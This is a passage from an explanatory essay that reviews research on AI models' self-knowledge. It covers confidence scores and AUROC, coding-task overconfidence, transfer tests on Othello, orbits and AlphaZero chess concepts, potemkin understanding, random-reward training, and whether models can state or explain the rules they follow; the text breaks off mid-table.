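The most accurate model had the least informative confidence. Earlier versions of the study reported that the accuracy ranking was the exact reverse of the ranking for informative confidence. Cacioli then found that the automatic marking had missed many correct answers inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Correcting this moved Mistral from first to third for informative confidence. A marking error that affects some models more than others can therefore look like a difference in self-knowledge. On a second set of questions, the two rankings were unrelated.

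Cacioli's measure doesn't fully solve the problem of unequal accuracy either. With accuracies this close, the adjustment makes almost no difference, and AUROC ranks the models in the same order. A more direct solution is to choose questions so that every model gets the same share right.

### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask for a number. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, asked ten fairly small open models to estimate, before answering multiple-choice questions, their chance of being correct. The estimates were almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.04). Stated numbers are also coarse. Cacioli cites a finding by Dai that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. The resulting ties push AUROC towards 0.5, even if the model has finer information.

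The probability a model assigns to its answer is a finer measure than the confidence it states. For a multiple-choice question, the tester can use the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, Cacioli averages the log-probabilities of the tokens, so that an answer doesn't score lower just because it is long. This average partly measures how predictable the wording is, so it may be low when a model knows the answer but could phrase it in several ways. It still tracks correctness much better than the stated numbers that Yax and colleagues collected, though the questions and models were different.

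Alternatively, the tester can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and calculate

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

where p is the probability the model gives to each word. This removes most of the effect of wording, but a model may accept anything plausible. In the Volvo B58 example, a similar score put "BMW" slightly above "Volvo". Still, the probability can separate right answers from wrong ones even when the model chooses the same word every time, as in the logic test.

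A model may also have learned from human text how confident to sound. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoids asking models about their confidence and has them play a game instead, modelled on experiments in which animals can opt out of difficult trials. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, with the aim of maximising the team's correct answers. The prompt first shows how the teammate did on earlier questions. A model that can detect which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

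Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions and compared whether they chose to answer each question with whether they had answered it correctly in an earlier test. After controlling for features such as topic and length, the correlation was never above 0.3. In the models that reveal token probabilities, the spread of probability over the options in the earlier test predicted these choices better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. The probability of the top answer predicted correctness in these models with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75. So models seem to use some internal signal of uncertainty, but that signal is an imperfect guide to correctness.

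Choices between answering and delegating have their own biases. Some models were very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always answered too often. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on this kind of game, also found that models differ in how readily they answer. A tester who only counted how often a model delegated would mistake this readiness for confidence.

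Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose choices raised its team's score above that of the better of the two players, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones.

### Predicting success on programming tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of completing each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident on average, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were no better at this, except in the Claude family.

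The researchers then added stakes by offering each model nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it completed the task and lost $1 if it failed, so accepting was profitable on average only when the chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could complete half of them, which made the comparison between models fairer. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts.

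Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profits stayed near zero. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve. It could already tell, to some extent, which tasks it could complete, and it profited by becoming more selective. Without that ability, declining contracts would not have raised its profits, because it would have turned down as many good ones as bad ones.

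In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks that typically required changes to several files. After one agent (a model that works through a task using tools) wrote the code, a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance it was correct. The researchers also collected estimates from agents that had seen only the task and the existing code.

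| | Tasks completed | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2-Codex** | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt, when they had less information, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code raises the reviewing agent's confidence. On one task, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% to 82% once the agent could see the new code, which was wrong.

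Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about the same amount for good code (0.11) as for bad code (0.12), so the instruction improved calibration without improving discrimination. A formula fitted to the ordinary estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But an agent that gave 35% every time would also have an ECE of about 0, so a low ECE doesn't show that an agent can tell good code from bad. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad code than for good code. This suggests that looking for bugs gave those models useful information, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

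A model's confidence can fall without becoming better informed. When the researchers asked Claude for estimates as it worked, its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. By contrast, Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on another set of coding tasks.

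Newer models may instead underestimate their general ability, which is what Variengien found in the December 2026 test described earlier. The models made few revisions to their estimates after testing themselves. Most of those revisions came from working out how recent their training data was and assuming that they must be a model released after that. These findings are compatible with the coding results, because a model can underestimate its overall ability and still be too optimistic about a particular piece of code.

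### Guessing and declining

A developer can also train a model to decline questions when it is unsure. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

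A model can know a lot and still have a high rate of guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer, but only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good discrimination either, because it doesn't show whether the model knew the answers to the questions it declined. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 3 wrong and declines 67, for a rate of 3/70, or about 4%. The tester could ask the declined questions again and insist on a best guess. If the model then got 2 right, it was good at recognising what it didn't know, but if it got 30 right, it had withheld about as much knowledge as it had shown.

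### Right answers without confidence

Some psychologists treat a mismatch between accuracy and confidence as evidence of unconscious knowledge. Zoltan Dienes, who worked on the letter-string experiments described earlier, uses two criteria. Under the guessing criterion, people have unconscious knowledge if they do better than chance on answers they believe are guesses. Under the zero-correlation criterion, they have it if they do better than chance overall but are no more confident when right than when wrong.

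For example, someone might sort 60 letter strings, call every judgment a guess, and get 39 right. Someone guessing at random would get at least 39 right less than 2% of the time, so this person probably knew something. If they had got 30 right, their reports of guessing would have been accurate. Their confidence is the same in both cases, so only their accuracy shows whether they had knowledge they were unaware of.

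A model's confidence can also fail to track correctness, whether the model has a competence it cannot express or none at all. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence estimates for its finished code had an AUROC of 0.51, so they barely distinguished the attempts that worked from those that failed. Yet the model completed 22% of the tasks, and it is very unlikely to have made correct changes across several files by luck. A tester who concluded from its confidence estimates that it lacked competence would have been wrong about those tasks.

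Flat confidence may also come from an insensitive test. Shanks and St. John's objection to verbal reports applies here too, because a model that reports 95% confidence in nearly every answer will meet the zero-correlation criterion even if its answer probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The tester should try other ways of getting a confidence score and include some very easy questions and some about invented people. If the score is no lower for the invented people, it is probably too insensitive to reveal subtler differences. The guessing criterion can also mislead, because a model trained to sound modest may call a well-supported answer a guess.

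Dienes distinguishes knowing that a judgment is right from knowing the structure it rests on. A native speaker, for example, may be certain that a sentence is ungrammatical and have no idea which rule it breaks. Confidence tests address only the first kind of knowledge, so a model could pass them and still be unable to describe the pattern behind its answers. The reverse also happens, as the uninformative "tip of the tongue" replies showed.

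### Knowing which questions are hard

A model can also discriminate well without access to its own knowledge, by recognising hard questions. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones, and reports high confidence on every easy question and low confidence on every hard one. Its AUROC is 0.75, but anyone who could tell the easy questions from the hard ones would have done equally well. Within each group its confidence never varies, so the AUROC is 0.5.

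Ackerman found signs of this in the Delegate Game. The models estimated how likely a typical college-educated person would be to know each answer. Combined with features of the questions, these estimates often predicted delegation at least as well as the models' own earlier results did. Some of the cues misled the models. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Singh and colleagues would not call it introspection when a model succeeds by using such cues, because the cues are in the question.

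To check whether a model's confidence reflects only how hard questions are in general, a tester can compare it with the accuracy of other models, as the consensus baseline does for self-reports. A stricter test uses pairs of questions that are equally hard for other models, where this model gets only one right. If the model is usually more confident on the question it gets right, its confidence reflects more than general difficulty.

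That information may still not be about truth. After finding that the stated estimates were nearly useless, Yax and colleagues trained the same ten models to predict their own accuracy, reading the prediction from their activations with a probe. On test topics outside the training data, the average correlation with accuracy rose to 0.73. But on most of those topics, confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The researchers define consistency as

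consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities / log of the number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model has no preference among the options and 1 if it is certain to choose one of them. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88, although its chance of answering correctly is 1%.

On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, chance level with four options, even on the many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

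Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect its own consistency on any subject but learns its accuracy only from its record on familiar questions, as an outside observer could. They found some support for this in predictions read from the middle of the network, where confidence still tracked consistency but largely lost its closer match with accuracy. A tester who checks a trained confidence score only on familiar topics will therefore overestimate how well the score detects confident errors on new ones.

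## Transfer to new tasks

Testing a confidence score on unfamiliar topics is one example of a more general check, which is whether a pattern transfers to new tasks. If a model has the claimed pattern, the pattern should help with other tasks that need it, even ones that look quite different. A shortcut that works only on the original task should help much less. Transfer tasks don't require the model to describe the pattern, so they suit patterns it can't put into words.

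### Choosing the tasks and the comparison

In Othello, each new piece turns over any opposing pieces it traps in a line, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour holds each square. Suppose a network has learned to predict legal moves from such lists, and someone claims that it keeps track of the board. A near task would be to predict legal moves after unusual openings. A far task would require an output the network has never had to produce, such as which colour has more pieces.

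Pretraining can help a network learn almost any task faster. The tester should therefore add a control task that is about as hard as counting colours but doesn't require tracking the board, such as judging whether more of the moves so far were in the top half or the bottom half. If pretraining helps as much with this task, the improvement in counting colours isn't evidence that the network tracks the board.

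To judge each task's difficulty, the tester can use it to train a network that lacks the pattern. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared a transformer pretrained on 20 million Othello games with one that had the same architecture but started from random weights. They fine-tuned both to answer questions about the board.

| | Random start | Pretrained on moves |
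|---|---|---|
| **Which colour has more pieces** | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| **Which half of the board has more black pieces** | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| **Whether black has more pieces along the edge** | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Pretraining helped with every question, so the network had learned something useful about the board by predicting moves. The edge question is a poor transfer task because the network without pretraining could learn it almost perfectly. Even the larger gains don't show that the pretrained network represented the whole board accurately, since a partial or slightly wrong representation would also help.

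### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The same researchers ran a more famous test with planets. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would go. Newton's law of gravitation also explains the motion and applies to other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only positions over time. When it predicted orbits one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

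The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output forces. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points and had it predict the rest. The predicted forces were visibly wrong in size and direction. As a positive control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it based each prediction on the two most similar known cases. It predicted the forces well from the same amount of data, so 1% was enough for a learner given the right quantities.

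In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It recovered Newton's law from the control's predictions in all five samples. From the transformer's predictions it produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. They conclude that the model behaves as if it had pieced together task-specific shortcuts instead of a single law.

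The poor predictions are good evidence that the model did not apply Newton's law, but the five formulas add little. Each was fitted to a random sample of one fine-tuned model's predictions, so they may be five bad fits to the same messy output. The larger test also put the model at a disadvantage, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which barely affects its orbit and so is hard to infer from the positions. The researchers reduced this problem by including two forces from every test system in the training data. They also tried a model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again got a nonsensical law.

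Three general-purpose models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted a smaller version of the task. Each prompt listed a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, which were not labelled as forces. Most of their predictions of the remaining values were poor. All three models could presumably recite Newton's law of gravitation, so they may have failed because they didn't recognise that the task called for it.

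### Many small tasks instead of one

A single new task can be unrepresentative, so Vafa and colleagues also developed the inductive bias probe, which is a series of small learning tasks rather than a classifier that reads activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations over others when several fit the data.

Their simplest example is a token moving along a row of five positions. Different sequences of steps can end in the same position. The tester gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences, and collects its predictions for new ones. Repeating this with 100 random labellings gives two measures:

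respecting state = share of pairs with the same position that get the same label

distinguishing state = share of pairs with different positions that get different labels

Measuring both whether a model respects state and whether it distinguishes state is necessary, because a model that outputs 0 every time respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing. On both rescaled measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer always predicted a legal next step in this game, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

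In the orbit version, the labels are numbers calculated from the masses, relative positions and velocities. The fine-tuned model often made similar predictions for very different physical states and different predictions for similar ones.

On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. The network with random weights scored about the same on the first measure (0.71) and higher on the second (0.84). These scores are hard to reconcile with the pretrained network's large advantage on the three board questions, unless it had learned only part of the board. Two findings support that explanation. The pretrained networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike when both allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but still implied the right legal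 moves.

Vafa and colleagues also write that models with better probe scores transfer better, but their paper omits the signs of the correlations. Recalculated from the published tables, the correlations between the combined measure and accuracy are negative on all three board questions (−0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so these results don't support using the probe to predict transfer.

### A different pattern, or a damaged one

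A model that fails the force test may still have learned something orderly about orbits. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the model that Vafa's team had released and traced part of its failure to how it received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins began training with unrelated representations, and the model never fully learned which ones were close together. This makes it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

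Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the past positions to keep small errors from building up. They then used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity. A fit of 1 means the probe recovered the quantity perfectly.

| | Fit for forces | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sees the last 2 positions** | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| **Model sees the last 100 positions** | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

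With a long history, the model seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it has too little history for that and represents the force instead. The model with the long history also predicted orbits more accurately. A tester looking for Newton's law would get a negative result from a model that has a different and, for its original task, better pattern. (Liu and colleagues didn't check whether the predictions depended on these quantities.)

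Fine-tuning can also damage the pattern it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with linear probes on the unchanged model. The probes recovered the inverse-square relation between force and distance. During fine-tuning, the model came to rely on mass, which is constant along an orbit, and to ignore the changing speed and distance. Across their experiments, probes on unchanged models reached correlations above 0.90 on unfamiliar cases, while correlations for methods that altered the model fell as low as about 0.05.

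Fine-tuning was also misleading in the other direction, giving good results for a simulated supernova that the original network had failed to learn to predict. So a fine-tuned model's success or failure may come from the fine-tuning itself.

The two replies conflict on one point. Liu and colleagues think the original model's map was too poor for it to represent gravity, whereas Internò and colleagues think such a model represented the physics until fine-tuning overwrote it. Either way, the force test alone can't show that a model has no pattern behind its orbits.

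### Chess ideas that had no name

Transfer can also reveal a pattern that nobody has stated, if another learner can pick it up from examples. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play better than any human.

Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers recorded the network's activations along the preferred line (z⁺) and along worse ones (z⁻), then looked for a direction v that separated them at every step:

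minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small favours a direction with few nonzero entries. Each solution is a candidate concept, and other positions that satisfy the same inequalities are examples of that concept.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. The student had to understand chess but choose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The researchers trained the student on some of a concept's positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so general training on a stronger player's games doesn't explain the gain. The researchers dropped another 27.1% of the remaining concepts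 because representations of human games could reconstruct them about as well as representations of AlphaZero's games could.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts without being told what they were. Each one solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
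|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and planned to retreat it to that square afterward. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

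The four people's combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The mean gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published standard error is 0.12, but if each concept is one observation, the counts of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The results are still some evidence of a gain, though they come from only four people.

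The cause of the grandmasters' gain is less certain. The machine experiment included a comparison with students given random positions, but no grandmaster studied examples of one concept and then took a test on another. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions might have encouraged the players to consider stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the study a proof of concept. The machine result is therefore firmer evidence that these positions share something a learner can use. The method does not put that shared concept into words, which is a separate problem.

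### Correct definitions and poor applications

AlphaZero had a skill it could not explain. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studied the reverse case, models that could explain a concept correctly but not use it. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains that in an ABAB poem the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completes such a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

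The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether each model could recognise, write and edit examples of the concepts it had defined correctly. The models answered a little over a quarter of the recognition questions incorrectly and failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The researchers reported these results as "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for recognition and 0.40 for each of the others. The recognition rate is higher because they doubled the error rate for that task so that guessing would score 1.

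The models applied these concepts correctly in most attempts, but their definitions were a poor guide to which attempts would fail. A person who can define a slant rhyme can usually recognise one, which is why teachers accept a definition as a sign of understanding. Language models may learn the definition and the skill separately, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. However, Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who know the definitions fail the same tasks, and relied instead on examples of mistakes that such people would not make.

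They also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then to classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so only about 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 still got roughly half of the editing tasks wrong, so inconsistency can't fully explain these failures.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) compares what models say with what they do in the same situations. The models play a game in which characters move objects between containers while others are out of the room. A team earns a point if the right player can name what is in a container. The model may first tell its teammate something or ask for information, either of which loses half a point, or it may do nothing. To choose well, it has to work out who knows what.

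The table gives average results for recent models that had to answer without written reasoning. For the actions, choosing at random between the two plausible options would score 50%.

| What the model has to work out | Chooses the right action | Answers a direct question | Chooses the right action when told who knows what |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether its teammate knows** | 89.3% | 95.0% | 98.1% |
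| **What its teammate believes** | 64.3% | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| **Whether it knows, itself** | 53.2% | 61.5% | 91.9% |

The models' answers about the teammate's beliefs were nearly perfect, but their actions were not. The last column shows that this wasn't because they misunderstood the rules. Ackerman concludes that they had trouble tracking beliefs in a form that could guide their choices.

The two tests in that row are not quite matched, though. The question covered only cases where the teammate was wrong, while the game also included cases where the teammate was right and needed no help. The models' typical error was to tell the teammate anyway. A model with a strong tendency to tell could answer every question correctly and still get half the actions wrong. A closer comparison would include a question about whether the teammate needs to be told, used in both kinds of case.

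In the bottom row, the models did poorly both when acting and when answering, so they showed little sign of knowledge in either form. But some reached human level on this task when they could reason in writing.

### Does fine-tuning find the pattern or create it?

When a model fails a transfer task but learns it after a little training, the fast learning suggests that the model already had much of what the task needs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the open model OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. Both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same further training, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. The versions must have differed in a way the first test didn't detect.

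But this was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, the model can learn to solve the problems during this training. The second version might already have had the skill, or it might just have been better prepared to learn it.

Mao and colleagues try to remove this ambiguity by giving rewards at random. They prove that such rewards carry no information about correctness:

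I(R; C | H, X) = 0

Here R is the reward, C is whether the answer was correct, X is the question and H is the training history. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A reward decided by coin toss carries no information about which answers are correct, so any systematic improvement has to come from what the model already has and from the questions themselves.

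Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped OLMo. Near the end, correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Shortly after developers switched the model to a more selective mix of training text, random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Half of the eight runs finished between 59% and 77.5%.

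When the researchers trained the last two versions on identical answers with identical random rewards, the newer one gained more (13.7 points against 2.9 with one set of answers, and 4.5 against 0.6 with the other). Its improvement therefore didn't come only from writing better answers for the random rewards to reinforce.

Random rewards are an unreliable test, however. Across twelve versions from that later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Picking the best run to report also requires the correct answers, which the method was meant to exclude. Reporting the average over all runs avoids this problem.

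A gain also need not come from stored arithmetic. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In one run, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. Training may therefore have encouraged the model to work through problems more usefully, and the researchers accept that it may simply have learned a better way of producing answers. That would still show that the model can do arithmetic, but not which pattern the ability depends on.

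Random rewards can help agents simply by making them explore more. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports that random rewards made agents in text environments try a wider range of actions and get stuck in loops less often. This can help an agent find more solutions even if it knows nothing more about its environment.

A failure to improve is also hard to interpret. Near the end of OLMo's pretraining, random rewards helped little, although correct rewards worked very well. The model may have lacked the skill and learned it from the correct rewards, or it may have had the skill in a form that training on random rewards rarely brought out.

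### Succeeding by another route

A model can pass a transfer task without the claimed pattern if the new task has its own shortcut. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested agents with a component that predicts how their surroundings will respond to each action. Some solved simple control tasks, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, even though these predictions went wrong within a few steps. In one agent, parts that had learned the task directly were compensating for the bad predictions. When the researchers removed those parts and made the agent plan with the predictions alone, its scores fell sharply on two of the three tasks.

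That kind of removal is a useful check when the tester can alter the model. Otherwise, the tester can use several far tasks that are unlikely to share a shortcut. For example, the Othello network's success at counting colours would be more convincing if the network could also learn which pieces a particular move would turn over.

A real pattern can also fail to transfer because it is tied to a context. For example, a model may name a band's bassist when given the band, but fail to name the band when given the bassist. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit feature worked outside ordinary sums, which no test of mental arithmetic would have revealed. To find out how widely a pattern applies, the tester can change the task one step at a time, first the format and then the question. If performance drops sharply when only the format changes, the pattern may be tied to the old format, and failure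 on the task with both changes is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

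## Trying to put the pattern into words

When a model passes a transfer test but describes the pattern wrongly, the tester still has to find out whether the model can't describe it better or the question was poor. One failed question is weak evidence, because it may not have been sensitive enough to detect the knowledge.

A sensible order starts with the attempts that change the model least. The tester can ask for the description in another format, let the model choose it from a list, and let the model reason in writing before it answers. If these fail, the tester can train the model on correct explanations, or have a second model read the first one's activations and describe them. If rewording the question is enough, the model could already describe the pattern. Success with the later methods is harder to interpret, because training may have given the model that ability, and a description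 by a second model isn't a self-report.

### Following a rule and stating it

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) made most of these attempts with simple rules, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". A model saw 64 short strings labelled true or false by a hidden rule, then labelled another. In separate tasks, it had to state the rule or choose it from two options, only one of which fitted the examples. To check that the model was following the intended rule and not a similar one, they altered some strings, for example by misspelling "receive" when the rule required that word. The table gives averages for the three rules that each model applied best.

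| | Labels ordinary strings correctly | Labels altered strings correctly | Chooses the right rule of two | States the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| **GPT-3** | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| **Curie, a smaller GPT-3** | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |

GPT-3 labelled nearly all the strings correctly but did no better than chance at choosing the rule. GPT-4 always chose the correct rule but failed to state more than a quarter of the rules. Asking a model to state the rule may be a less sensitive test than asking it to choose one, although a model can also choose the right option just because it resembles the examples more closely.

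The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it correctly labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings for each of ten rules. It never stated the rule correctly in 200 test cases. When given two options to choose from, it beat chance on about half of the rules. When the researchers trained it on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, it still scored zero on seven of the ten and above 15% on only one. Adding written reasoning steps to the prompt didn't help.

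This is about as thorough a record as anyone has of failed attempts to get a model to state a known pattern, but a better method might still work. Sherburn and colleagues point out that nine rules give a model little variety to learn from. GPT-3 was also a base model, and the fine-tuning had taught it to reply with a single label, which may have made it worse at writing explanations. GPT-4's success has a different weakness as evidence, because the model could have worked out the rule by rereading the strings in the prompt, as in the experiments with artificial grammars.

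### What newer models can state

Newer models still have trouble stating rules. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, gave models accounts of past adventures and had them choose a weapon to defeat a new guardian. In one version, the guardian's class determines the weapon's size and the guardian's role determines the weapon's colour, but the accounts never state this. The researchers scored each model on how efficiently it succeeded, so that trying every weapon would earn little. They also asked it to state the rule. People beat the strongest model by 13% on acting and by 30% on stating the rule.

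Only seven people took part. The models included small commercial ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the best models may do better. People aren't always good at putting patterns into words either. In the human study that Loo and colleagues built on, people's descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to apply.

Conversely, models can identify a rule but fail to use it, as they did when they defined concepts correctly but applied them badly. *ICLWorld* (2026) tests agents on tasks that are nearly impossible to complete without following a particular rule. GPT-6 Astra chose the right rule in 97.3% of questions about computer tasks and 98.0% of questions about robot tasks, but it completed only 57.7% and 19.6% of the corresponding tasks.

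A description can be useful without stating a complete rule. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much a model's explanation helps someone predict its other answers. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model predicts what the first will answer about another patient who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

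gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.30. The 18 models in the study, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had gains between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the sycophancy forecasts, perhaps because the model is explaining a single decision made in the same response.

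However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The positive result may also depend on the kind of decision. A patient record lists a few factors that an explanation can mention. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a similar measure on mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended prompts, and the explanations of two Qwen models didn't help the predicting models at all. After training, the Qwen models gave confident, specific accounts of what would have changed their behaviour, but these were often wrong and misled the predicting models.

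### Training a model to explain itself

Training on explanations has worked better for other kinds of questions. The researchers who taught models the tastes of fictitious characters also trained them on examples of accurate reports. According to Singh and colleagues, this raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from about 0.5 to about 0.75, on kinds of choices the examples didn't cover. Reports about the models' pre-existing preferences improved by a similar amount, so the models apparently learned something more general than a set of answers. But one Qwen3 model's reports improved with more training on choices alone, so a study like this needs a comparison model that gets equally long training without the reports.

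*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* applies the same idea to what happens inside a model. The researchers used experiments to find the right answers to three kinds of question: what text activates a given feature, what the model would output if someone swapped one of its activations, and what it would answer if a hint, such as "Hint: B" after a multiple-choice question, were removed from the prompt. The table shows how often each explainer correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's output would change and what the output would be.

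| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | After swapping an activation | After removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B, untrained** | 5.0% | 8.9% |
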